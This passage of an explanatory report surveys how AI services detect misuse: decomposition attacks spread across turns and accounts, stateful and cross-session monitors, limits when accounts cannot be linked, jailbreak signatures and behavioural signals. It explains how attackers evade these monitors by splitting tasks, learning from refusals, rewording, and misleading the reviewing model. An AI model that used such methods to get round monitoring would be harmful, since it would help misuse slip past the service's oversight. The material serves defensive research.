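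This rule only adds up the suspicion raised by individual turns. A model that reads all four turns together might recognise a plan that none of them reveals alone. Half of the runs also relied on a keyword scorer, which is likely to miss a reworded request. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been triggered by failed attacks, because the count includes any alarm in a conversation that didn't end in a jailbreak. The audit shows that adding up turn scores worked badly against these attacks, but it doesn't show how well a capable model would do with the full text.

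*THRD* (2026) describes a later monitor that takes the order of turns into account, for example whether the subject becomes steadily more sensitive. The monitor also evaluates the AI service's answers, but only after the user has received them, and uses the result at the next turn. Its designers accept this delay because one partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful task.

### Keeping a record of each user

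A monitor that reads one conversation at a time cannot combine the parts of a task if the attacker opens a new conversation for each part. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measured how much attackers gain this way and whether a record of the user's history helps to detect them.

The researchers needed questions on which a strong model would make a difference. They generated multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and kept those that several strong models answered the same way, that Claude models refused, and that weaker models usually got wrong. About 1% of the questions passed every filter, which left 50.

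In the attack, a weak model without safeguards splits each question into parts, asks a strong model to answer them and combines the answers. GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions when asked directly, so the attacker got only 1.3% right. Decomposition raised this to 50.6%, while the best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. On several other models, ordinary jailbreaks did about as well as decomposition or better, so the advantage was largest where the safeguards were strong.

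The decomposed prompts were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposed prompts. After training on examples of the same attacks, its AUC rose to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on decomposed prompts.

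Brown and colleagues then tried to classify users instead of prompts. Their first monitor checked each user's most recent prompts. It worked when a large share of those prompts were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by adding harmless ones. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, a window of 30 prompts usually contains no harmful ones.

Their second monitor kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history, however old they were, and gave them to a language model to judge together:

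| Model | AUC for single prompts | AUC for users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more from the history. This makes sense if the task is to work out how several prompts fit together, because that takes more general reasoning than scoring a single prompt.

An AUC of 0.86 still leaves many errors. At a setting that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the monitor's flags were correct. That share held up reasonably well even when the attacker diluted each harmful prompt with thousands of harmless ones. The test was difficult in one respect, because the harmless users also asked about subjects such as hazardous biology. Most real users don't, so they should be easier to clear.

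The monitor also has to link requests that come from the same user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch between accounts, but note that this takes effort and money, especially if the service verifies identity or payment, and that the switching may itself look unusual.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers who protect image classifiers had already tried to keep evidence across accounts. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it very slightly. Attackers who can't see the model's internals usually have to submit many nearly identical pictures to find the right change. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed detecting this series of queries instead of the final altered picture.

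One defence compared each query with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account if the queries were too similar. Since an attacker can open more accounts cheaply, a later defence called Blacklight compared each query with earlier ones from all users and rejected near-duplicates. Blacklight cleared its records once a day. The Blacklight paper estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish an attack.

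*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested Blacklight, the 2019 defence and two others against adaptive attacks. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from close to 0% against the best defence to almost 100% against all four on several sets of images. Attackers could use the defences' rejections and bans to learn how similar two queries could be without being blocked. A monitor that openly blocks requests therefore gives attackers information they can use to evade it, even while it collects evidence about them.

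The operator can't solve this just by broadening the definition of "similar", because that would block harmless queries more often. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on how many attacks such a defence can detect, and described the trade-off with false positives as fundamental.

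Another difficulty is that two parts of one harmful task may have no words in common. A monitor for an AI service has to recognise that they are related, which is much harder than matching two attempts to alter the same picture, because those look almost identical.

### From clusters to live monitoring

Anthropic used Clio, which groups similar conversations into clusters, to find misuse by networks of accounts whose conversations each looked acceptable alone. Clio is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. But it analyses conversations in batches, so it isn't designed to stop an attack in progress, and it can't find a single extreme case unlike any other. Tamkin and colleagues treat its clusters as leads for human investigators and don't take automatic action based on clusters alone.

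Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this kind of clustering while requests arrive. It handles each request in up to five steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor rates the request and the conversation so far from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
2. **Embed.** A second model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
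3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster. The request joins the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.
4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps its most suspicious texts, without duplicates, and the system adds up the highest scores.
5. **Escalate.** A language model reviews the request alongside related texts from other sessions, then allows or refuses it. This happens only if the cluster has collected enough evidence or the request is suspicious by itself.

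Suppose the thief from the retailer example uses five accounts to ask for five parts of the copying script, and the requests score 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.35. A standard monitor that refuses anything above 0.8 would let them all through. If they land in the same cluster, their scores add up to 2.1. With a threshold of 2, the fifth request triggers a review, but the thief already has the first four answers by then. The reviewing model can compare all five requests.

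Five engineers who ask similar questions about backups could produce the same total, so the reviewing model has to tell the two groups apart. Its instructions treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session. That helps against an attacker with many accounts, but a popular harmless topic also appears in many sessions.

This step is quick because the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster averages rather than with every earlier text. For about 99% of requests, the total delay was close to the standard monitor's. The rest took longer, mainly because they waited for the reviewing model.

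### How many more attacks does it catch?

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an automated attacker. A weak model supervised several GPT-5.2 agents and gave each one a narrow task that looked like ordinary engineering. The overall goal was to solve difficult cybersecurity exercises, so no real system was at risk. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone, but it solved about 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help.

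Brown and colleagues mixed the agents' conversations with harmless ones from public collections of coding and web tasks. They used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, for the standard and the stateful monitor:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
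| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations. To catch as many campaigns, the standard monitor refused something in 9.01% of harmless conversations. The stateful monitor also stopped attacks up to about 30% earlier, which helps because each answer before the first refusal may bring the attacker closer to the goal.

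The improvement from 55% to 65.8% is real but moderate, amounting to about five campaigns in a test of 50 attack tasks. The table may also overstate how many attacks either monitor would defeat, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses just one of its harmful requests. An attacker might rephrase that request and carry on, unless the operator also investigates the accounts. The same definition applies to both monitors, so it doesn't favour either.

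All the attacks came from the same automated system, and its tasks may share a style that makes them easier to cluster. Human attackers with different habits could be harder to cluster.

### What happens at realistic base rates?

That test had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones, a far higher rate than most services are likely to face for serious misuse. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor makes 1.47 false refusals for each harmful conversation in the test, so even if it refused every harmful conversation, only about 40% of its refusals would be correct. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, it would make about 1,470 false refusals for each harmful conversation, and at most one refusal in roughly 1,500 would be correct.

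The rate is also about 29 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifier system refused in its trial (0.05%). An operator could hardly use these settings to block requests across all users. They would work better for a service with few users and a high risk of attack, or for choosing cases for investigators.

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Their table doesn't clearly show this, since the gain is about 11 percentage points at 100 to 1 and between 6 and 12 at 10 to 1. The stateful monitor does catch fewer campaigns in the larger stream, but partly because its false positive rate is lower there.

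The advantage is likely to shrink as clusters receive more harmless traffic. Suppose one harmless text in 1,000 gets a moderately suspicious score, and a cluster needs five such texts to trigger a review. A cluster with 100 harmless texts a day will rarely reach five, but one with 100,000 will collect about 100, enough to keep triggering reviews without any attack. The operator can raise the threshold, make the clusters smaller or shorten the memory, but each change also makes a distributed attack easier to miss.

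### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They had full knowledge of the system, including each request's score and cluster, and could clear its memory. Real attackers would have much less information.

The red-teamers found two weaknesses. They could get related requests assigned to different clusters, which delayed review, and ambiguous texts stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related clusters and keeping only the most suspicious distinct texts as evidence.

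The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the red-teamers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false information. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, although with so few sessions the true rate could still be about 90%. The first result is more worrying because a model that reads attackers' text can itself be manipulated.

The monitor helped much more against ordinary jailbreaks than Brown and colleagues expected. People developing a jailbreak try many variants, often under different user names, and the variants tend to end up near each other. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only at first.

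Monitoring across sessions could make it considerably harder to find a jailbreak. The automated attack that beat the safeguards of Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed about 660,000 queries, and its developers used accounts that were exempt from bans. An attacker without that exemption would have to hide all those related queries from a monitor that can compare sessions. Once the jailbreak is finished, however, the attacker may need to use it only a few times.

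### TwinGate: monitoring without account data

The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues uses session labels to distinguish repetition by one user from evidence across several users. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no reliable information about its users and receives only a mixed stream of text.

TwinGate creates two embeddings for each request. The first comes from an ordinary model and reflects the request's literal meaning. The second comes from a model that Sun and colleagues trained on harmful goals and their harmless-looking parts. The training moved the embeddings of each goal's parts close together, even when the parts concerned different subjects, and pushed the embeddings of harmless requests away from them.

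When a request arrives, TwinGate first checks whether it is nearly identical to an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, so a common harmless question doesn't trigger an alarm merely because many people ask it. Otherwise, it compares the request's second embedding with those of all stored requests and blocks the request if any of them is close enough.

TwinGate needs only one related request to trigger a block, but the first part of an attack always gets through. In one test, the first block came at the attacker's 2.65th request on average. When Sun and colleagues raised the requirement to three related requests, the share of harmful goals that TwinGate interrupted fell from 77% to 51%.

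On goals that weren't in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful goals, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. A monitor that checked a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the window monitor was designed for a single user's session but was tested here on all users' requests at once.

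TwinGate's false positive rate is per request, while the 1.47% rate from Brown and colleagues is per conversation, so TwinGate's much lower figure isn't directly comparable. At a rate of 0.2% per request, a harmless conversation with ten requests has about a 2% chance of at least one false block if errors are independent. The two systems may therefore disturb harmless users about equally often. Their detection rates aren't comparable either, because TwinGate was tested on written questions from safety benchmarks, while the other monitor was tested on agents working on security exercises.

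Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against adaptive attacks. An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording the requests raised this to 16%, and full knowledge of the system raised it to 18%. More attempts usually help an attacker against a stateless classifier, but they didn't help much here, because each failure added to TwinGate's memory and made the next related request easier to recognise. However, TwinGate's developers ran these tests themselves, and the image defences also looked strong until other researchers attacked them.

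Memory is a practical limit. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold six million requests, but the system slowed down sharply at seven million. TwinGate can handle more than 1,700 requests a second, so at full speed it would fill that space in about an hour. Sun and colleagues save space by merging similar old requests. Detection remained good when the memory had room for a quarter of the requests in the test, but declined noticeably at 15%. At full speed, a quarter of one day's requests is about 37 million, far more than one such processor can hold. To catch someone who waits weeks between the parts of an attack, a service would need far more hardware and have to keep user data for much longer.

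Without account data, TwinGate can't establish whether related requests come from the same person, and more memory wouldn't change that. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the goal of burning down a house for the insurance money is split into questions about overloaded circuits and old wiring. Two electricians might ask the same questions on the same afternoon, and TwinGate couldn't distinguish them from one person planning the fire.

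## What happens when an attacker's accounts cannot be linked?

The two electricians would be a problem for any monitor, not only TwinGate. Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, later studied the limits of the whole approach. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how well any monitor could do when an attacker splits a task across accounts that the service can't connect. They assumed an ideal monitor with the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and perfect recognition of what each request provides. It lacked only the knowledge of who ends up with the answers.

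### What the service knows and what it doesn't

Suppose the thief from the retailer example opens five accounts, asks for one part of the copying script from each, and joins the parts on a laptop. Sun and colleagues separate three facts that people tend to run together:

| Fact | In the thief's case | Can the service know it? |
|---|---|---|
| What each request provides | One part of a copying script | Usually, from the text |
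| Which requests the service can link | None, because the accounts have nothing in common | Yes, from its own records |
| Who combines the answers | The thief | Not from the requests alone |

The number of accounts doesn't show whether someone is combining the answers. Several people at a small company may share one account and never combine their answers, while an attacker may use five seemingly unrelated accounts and collect all the answers on one laptop. A monitor that judges each account separately misses the attacker, but one that adds up everybody's requests treats strangers as accomplices.

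### Two worlds with the same records

If three of these requests arrive one morning from three new accounts, the accounts could all belong to the thief, or they could belong to engineers at three different companies who never meet. The service's records could be identical in both cases, down to the wording, times and network addresses.

The monitor has the same input in both worlds when the first request arrives, so it makes the same decision, assuming any random numbers it draws are also the same. The records therefore still match when the second request arrives, and likewise for the third. If the monitor allows all three, the thief has a working script in the first world, but nobody has one in the second. The service cannot determine which world it is in by analysing the records.

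A more capable model wouldn't change this, because it would compute its suspicion scores, summaries and draft answers from the same records, so those would match too. To tell the worlds apart, the service needs evidence from outside those records, such as a check of who owns the accounts.

The argument depends on the records being identical. One person's accounts often share a payment card or are active at the same hours. Sun and colleagues let their ideal monitor use every such clue, so their result concerns an attacker who has left none.

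### The price of stopping one attempt

A monitor that can't identify the attacker can still refuse requests, but it will also refuse some harmless users. Suppose an attacker's task needs three pieces, which 10, 4 and 7 harmless users also request. The service only has to withhold one piece, and withholding the second affects the fewest harmless users. It receives five requests for that piece and can't tell which is the attacker's, so it has to refuse all five to be sure of stopping the attack. If it refuses all five half the time, it refuses two harmless requests on average and stops half the attacks.

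Sun and colleagues proved that no monitor can do better than this when the attacker tries each piece once and nothing in the records marks the attacker's request:

attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

*B* is the average number of harmless requests that the service blocks, and *D* is the smallest number it would have to block to stop every task. *D* is the sum of harmless users' requests for one piece of each task, the piece that the fewest of them ask for. The "max" only keeps the result from falling below zero.

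The main set has 91 tasks made up of 365 operations. If each operation has one harmless user requesting it, the service must block one harmless request per task for full protection. *D* is therefore 91, or 24.9% of the 365 harmless requests. A service that will block at most 1% of them can block only 3.65, which leaves the attacker with a 96% chance of success.

Sun and colleagues also did the calculation with the 11,393 harmless requests they had collected, between 10 and 53 for each piece. *D* rises to 1,998, and full protection costs 17.5%. The service could save money by blocking only the tasks that are cheapest to stop. Stopping the cheapest quarter costs 2.2% but leaves no protection against the other three quarters.

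The formula assumes that no two tasks share a piece. When tasks do share pieces, one refusal can disrupt several of them. In a version where 80% of the pieces were shared, the figure for full protection fell from 17.5% to 13.4%, which is still far more than most services would accept.

### When harmless users are recognisable

The service wrongly refuses far fewer requests if harmless users keep returning under accounts it knows. It can then choose one piece of each task and refuse the first request for that piece from any unfamiliar account. In the best case, all the harmless requests for a piece come from one familiar group, which is refused only once. The service then wrongly refuses 91 of 11,393 harmless requests, or 0.8%, and an attacker who arrives from a new account fails every time.

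If every harmless user also arrives from a new account, the figure goes back up to 17.5%. Real services presumably fall in between. Sun and colleagues randomly grouped the harmless requests in 800 different ways and allowed the service to refuse 1% of the requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and most results lay between 36% and 91%.

Honest newcomers are also worse off when accounts cannot be linked. In *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online communities where anyone can get a new identity. Cooperation can survive there if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a reputation, but Friedman and Resnick count that treatment as a loss to society. On an AI service, the people treated this way would include every new customer with a legitimate need for the piece.

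Repeated attempts remove most of the defender's advantage. Each try gives the attacker another chance, while the service must still stay within its limit on wrongful refusals. If that limit is 1%, attack success in the defender's best case rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

Attackers also learn from refusals what gets through, while the service can't tell whether it stopped a thief or an engineer. In one simulation, attackers who adjusted to refusals typically succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who didn't. To withstand unlimited attempts, the service would have to refuse at least one piece of each task to everyone, every time.

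### The experiment

Sun and colleagues then tested actual monitors. They generated programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them only in an isolated environment. A task qualified if commercial models refused it outright, a weaker model without safeguards couldn't do it alone, and the answers to separate, acceptable-looking requests combined into a working program. Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 qualified, and 91 of those had enough harmless requests to match every piece.

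The 11,393 matched requests are for the same pieces in a harmless setting, and their answers passed the same software tests. Each matched request alternated with the original in the attacker's role, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising a particular wording. A monitor stayed within its limits if it refused at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones.

Five of the eight scoring methods were good at recognising what a request provided, separating requests for the pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. But all eight were close to guessing, which gives 0.5, at separating the original attack requests from the matched harmless ones, with scores between 0.49 and 0.54.

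Several methods at first seemed nearly perfect at this second task because every matched request in the data opened with the same 162 characters and no attack request did. When Sun and colleagues deleted that opening, the methods' apparent ability disappeared.

The final test used 11 families of tasks that were new to the monitors. The table shows what happened when the attacker tried each piece once:

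| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier that scores each request alone | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Matching requests to a list of known pieces | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Language model given descriptions of the forbidden tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Language model given a summary of earlier requests | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Perfect recognition, all accounts counted together | 0% | 25.5% |
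| Perfect recognition, each account counted separately | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Every monitor that stayed within both limits let through at least 99% of attacks, and 100% with a second attempt. Poorly chosen thresholds explain only a little of this. When Sun and colleagues reset the thresholds using the test tasks themselves, the best monitor within the 1% limit still let 96% of attacks succeed.

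The last three rows show that a monitor that recognises every piece perfectly still either fails completely or refuses a quarter of the matched harmless requests, depending on how it groups the accounts. If the monitor can identify who combines the answers, it solves the problem without refusing any of those harmless requests.

### How far do the results carry over?

The test included adapted versions of TwinGate and of the monitor from Brown and colleagues, which had caught more attacks than a standard monitor in their own tests. Within the limits, both adaptations refused nothing. This result is a poor guide to how the original systems would perform. The adapted Brown monitor used a small, 2-billion-parameter language model that received at most 400 characters of each request, while a typical matched request had more than 6,000. A stronger model with the full text would surely recognise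 more, though it still couldn't distinguish the two worlds. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the parts can hide evidence from their monitor.

The harmless traffic matters more. Sun and colleagues made the matched harmless requests by rewriting the attackers' requests, so the two were bound to be similar. Nobody knows how many real users ask for exactly the pieces an attack needs. With only one harmless request for each attack request, the monitor that used a summary of earlier requests stayed within its limits and held the attack success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but the rate reached 84% by the fifth.

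The 1% limit also applies only to people who ask for the same pieces as an attacker, and these may be a tiny share of all users. In one simulation, their requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. Refusing a quarter of them would affect about 0.016% of all harmless requests, less than a third of the 0.05% that Anthropic's classifiers refused in their trial. Sun and colleagues warn that this way of counting can make a monitor's burden on harmless users look smaller than it is, and the people it turns away would all be in the same line of work. That burden may still be acceptable for a dangerous capability that few honest people need, but it would be much harder to justify for everyday programming.

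All the tasks were synthetic and about programming. The models that refused the full tasks but answered the pieces were DeepSeek's, as they were on one day in July 2026. Other subjects and models could give different numbers, but the two-worlds argument doesn't depend on any of these choices.

### Are real accounts ever unlinkable?

Large operations have left many traces that link their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchances for training their own models. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic still connected the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other technical data. The accounts of one company, DeepSeek, also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

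This is good evidence that many accounts are harder to keep unlinked than the model assumes. But those accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, and many of the prompts were variations on the same few. An attack in the experiment needed only three or four requests on average, so an investigator would have far less to compare. Successes like these also don't show how many operations Anthropic failed to link.

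An attacker may also get the answers before anyone links the accounts. The Indian news site ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba a later campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

New accounts are cheap as well. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracked the black-market price of passing the text-message check that many websites require at sign-up. The price averaged $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. Japanese SIM cards cost more, and buyers there must show photo ID. Five accounts for the thief would cost $1.30 at the American price and about $25 at the Japanese one. These are averages across many kinds of platform, so accounts on an AI service may cost more. Some purchases also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American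 Facebook accounts, one seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

The same weakness limits detectors outside AI services. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) presents a method that detects manipulators by finding accounts that keep reappearing where the results look distorted. The method may fail if manipulators use each account only once.

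### Douceur's result on fake identities

Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without anyone in charge. Such a network may store copies of a file on several machines for safety, but the copies don't protect the file if one attacker is pretending to be all of those machines. Douceur proved that without a trusted central authority, an attacker can always present several identities, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

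A network can require a computing task, such as solving a hard puzzle, for each identity. But the weakest honest computer must be able to complete the task, so an attacker with 50 times that computer's resources can support 50 identities. The network must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker can reuse one computer to pass the test for any number of identities, one after another. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones also fails, because enough dishonest members can vouch for any number of fake identities.

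Douceur's proof doesn't rule out a solution for an AI service, because the company that runs the service is a central authority. The proof still explains why cheap substitutes for checking identity work poorly. A sign-up fee is a test of resources, and if students can afford it, a well-funded attacker can afford it many times over. A monthly subscription should work somewhat better than a single fee, because the attacker has to keep paying for all the accounts at once.

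A central authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if it gives each person just one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way to ensure this. In practice, someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities.

### Evidence a service could add

Identity checks come closest to providing the information the monitor lacks, because they can show that two accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI has used them to limit how fast anyone can collect accounts. Singh reported in Business Standard in 2025 that one government ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, the thief would need almost a year to verify five organisations with one passport.

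These checks apply to only some users. Anthropic asks for a photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, in a few situations, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 allows Anthropic to request ID from a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. An attacker whose requests all look harmless may never be flagged. Requiring ID before anyone can get a particular sensitive piece, as the verified-access programmes do, would help more.

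A genuine ID can still identify the wrong person. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) describes a criminal who took over identity checks that victims had completed themselves. Because of cases like this, a service may need to check the device as well as the document, though Fingerprint sells tools for recognising devices and so has an interest in the problem. If five accomplices each use their own passport, even perfect identity checks will only establish that they are five different people, and the service won't know that they are combining their answers.

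Payment details are weaker evidence, but services already have them. A shared card can link accounts that otherwise look unrelated, as it did with DeepSeek's. Separate cards do little to show whether five accounts belong to one attacker or to five strangers.

A rate limit on each account hardly affects an attacker who needs only one request from each. A limit on attempts per person would be much more useful, because a second attempt helps the attacker so much. But the service can enforce that limit only if it knows which accounts belong to the same person. Rate limits therefore add no evidence about whether accounts are linked, though they can make evidence from identity checks or payments more useful.

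Restricting tools reduces what the attacker can do with an answer. The service could run a customer's program in its own closed environment and return only the result, so the attacker would have no code to combine elsewhere. The service would also have a record of what the program did, which the requests alone don't provide. But an engineer who needs a script for the company's own servers would have to get it from another service.

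## What do signatures and behavioural signals still catch in AI services?

The attacker in the experiment by Sun and colleagues left nothing that connected one account to another. Many real attackers are less careful. They paste published jailbreaks or send requests faster than anyone could type. AI services can catch them with signatures and behavioural signals, often without working out what a request is for.

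### Known jailbreaks and their near copies

A service that has found a jailbreak can store it and compare new prompts with it. An exact comparison fails as soon as the user changes one word, so a common alternative compares short runs of words. Take two harmless prompts:

- "please summarise the attached sales report for me"
- "kindly summarise the attached sales report for me today"

The first prompt contains six runs of three consecutive words and the second contains seven. They share five runs, and there are eight different runs in total, so the similarity is 5/8, or 63%. The prompt "give me the main points of the figures I enclosed" means much the same thing but shares no runs with either, so its similarity to each is zero.

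Checking prompts for similarity to known jailbreaks works well against people who copy published ones, because they tend to keep the long text and change only the question at the end. If someone replaces the last 20 words of a 500-word jailbreak, the similarity is still about 92%. A skilled attacker who rewrites the whole text escapes detection.

In November 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, tried to block whole families of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. In their paper *Rapid Response*, a language model writes many variations of each new jailbreak, and the defender uses them to update a filter. One of the filters they compared was a list of text patterns written by a language model, which is close to the original form of signature detection. The best filter was a fine-tuned classifier. With one example from each family, it cut the success rate of further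 attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. If half the attacks had worked before, about 0.2% and 3% would still work.

Someone still has to notice the first example of an attack. Anthropic then used machine-written variations when it trained its Constitutional Classifiers. Its later classifier against the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 also began with one reported attack.

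### Hashes of known images

Online services that accept pictures commonly hash them and compare the results with hashes of child abuse images that investigators have identified. Resizing a picture changes its ordinary file hash completely, so services use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares and records a one or a zero for each of 64 pairs of neighbouring squares, depending on which square is brighter. Resizing the picture may change two or three of these digits, so the service could treat two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in at most five places.

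If the ones and zeros of unrelated pictures were random, the chance of a false match in one comparison would be:

(1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 + 7,624,512) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹³

The numbers in brackets count the ways two hashes can differ in each number of places from zero to five. With a million images on the list, about one harmless upload in 2.2 million would match by chance. This simple hash would produce more false matches than that in practice, because real pictures aren't random. Many have a bright sky above dark ground, for example. Services use longer and more elaborate hashes.

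Signature matching suits child sexual abuse images unusually well because the pictures are illegal whatever the user wants them for. But a hash can't match a new picture, including one that an AI model has just generated. A service needs a classifier to detect new pictures, and classifiers make more serious mistakes. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account after its classifier flagged photographs he had taken of his young son's infection for a doctor. The police found no crime, but Google didn't restore the account.

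### Addresses, cards and other shared indicators

When Anthropic shuts down an operation, it often gives other companies the network addresses, domain names and account names that the attackers used. Those companies can search their own records for the same details, much as British organisations did with the indicators for APT33.

The same kind of evidence connects accounts within one service. A French advertising company ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent, but their shared hosting led Anthropic's investigators to a single Claude account. In two surveillance operations linked to Chinese security bodies, the users connected through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

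A VPN address is weak evidence alone, because many strangers share it. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an abusive network. Of the abusive accounts, 60% use a certain VPN, half use a disposable e-mail address and half pay with a virtual card. Among ordinary accounts the shares are 2%, 1% and 2%. If the habits are independent of each other, the result is:

| Signals that an account must show | Abusive accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Precision |
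|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | 600 | 19,980 | 3% |
| VPN and disposable e-mail | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| VPN, disposable e-mail and virtual card | 150 | 4 | 97% |

The strictest rule misses 85% of the abusive accounts, and its high precision may not hold, because people who care about their privacy may well do all three things at once. If a tenth of the ordinary VPN users did, the rule would flag about 2,000 of them and its precision would drop to 7%. Anthropic found a very similar combination, with home internet connections in place of the VPN, in accounts it attributed to Alibaba. Banning everybody who fits that description would be a mistake.

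Attackers can also replace some indicators faster than they used to. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until none did. Hashes of the earlier versions would then be of little use. Anthropic warns that such groups could, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can write them.

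### Volume, timing, location and tool use

Anthropic often writes that it has built detections around an operation's "behavioural signature". The phrase combines the two older methods, since it means a stored description of how a particular group behaves. The September report contains examples of several kinds:

| Signal | What the attackers did | Who else might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A studio's fake dating profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks | A popular, honest companion app |
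| Timing | A hacking group's AI agents kept working while its members were away | Any company with overnight jobs |
| Location | Iranian propagandists registered through VPNs and foreign phone numbers | A traveller, or a dissident in the same country |
| Output format | A Bangladeshi fake-news program always asked for 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions | A marketing firm with a template |
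| Tool use | A hacking group made thousands of calls to software that takes finished programs apart | A security researcher |

These signals are useful in cases like the dating studio, whose exchanges with Claude looked like ordinary role-play. Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese networks that resell access to AI models, and Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often catches such accounts.

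A signature can also flag activity it wasn't meant to catch. In a case from Kenya, someone had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and make them look like the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens. The same person used the same template to advertise shops, so a detector built around the template would flag the advertising too, unless it also considered the subject.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with. An API key is a password that lets a program use an AI service, and a thief who has one appears in the records as its owner. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' real owners. Each account's age and payment details were those of an honest customer. The 1980 report by James P. Anderson Co. called this kind of intruder a masquerader, and the defence is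 still to look for departures from the owner's habits. A sudden series of attempts to break into websites should stand out if the owner runs a customer service chatbot, but may not if the owner is a security company.

### What first exposed the published cases

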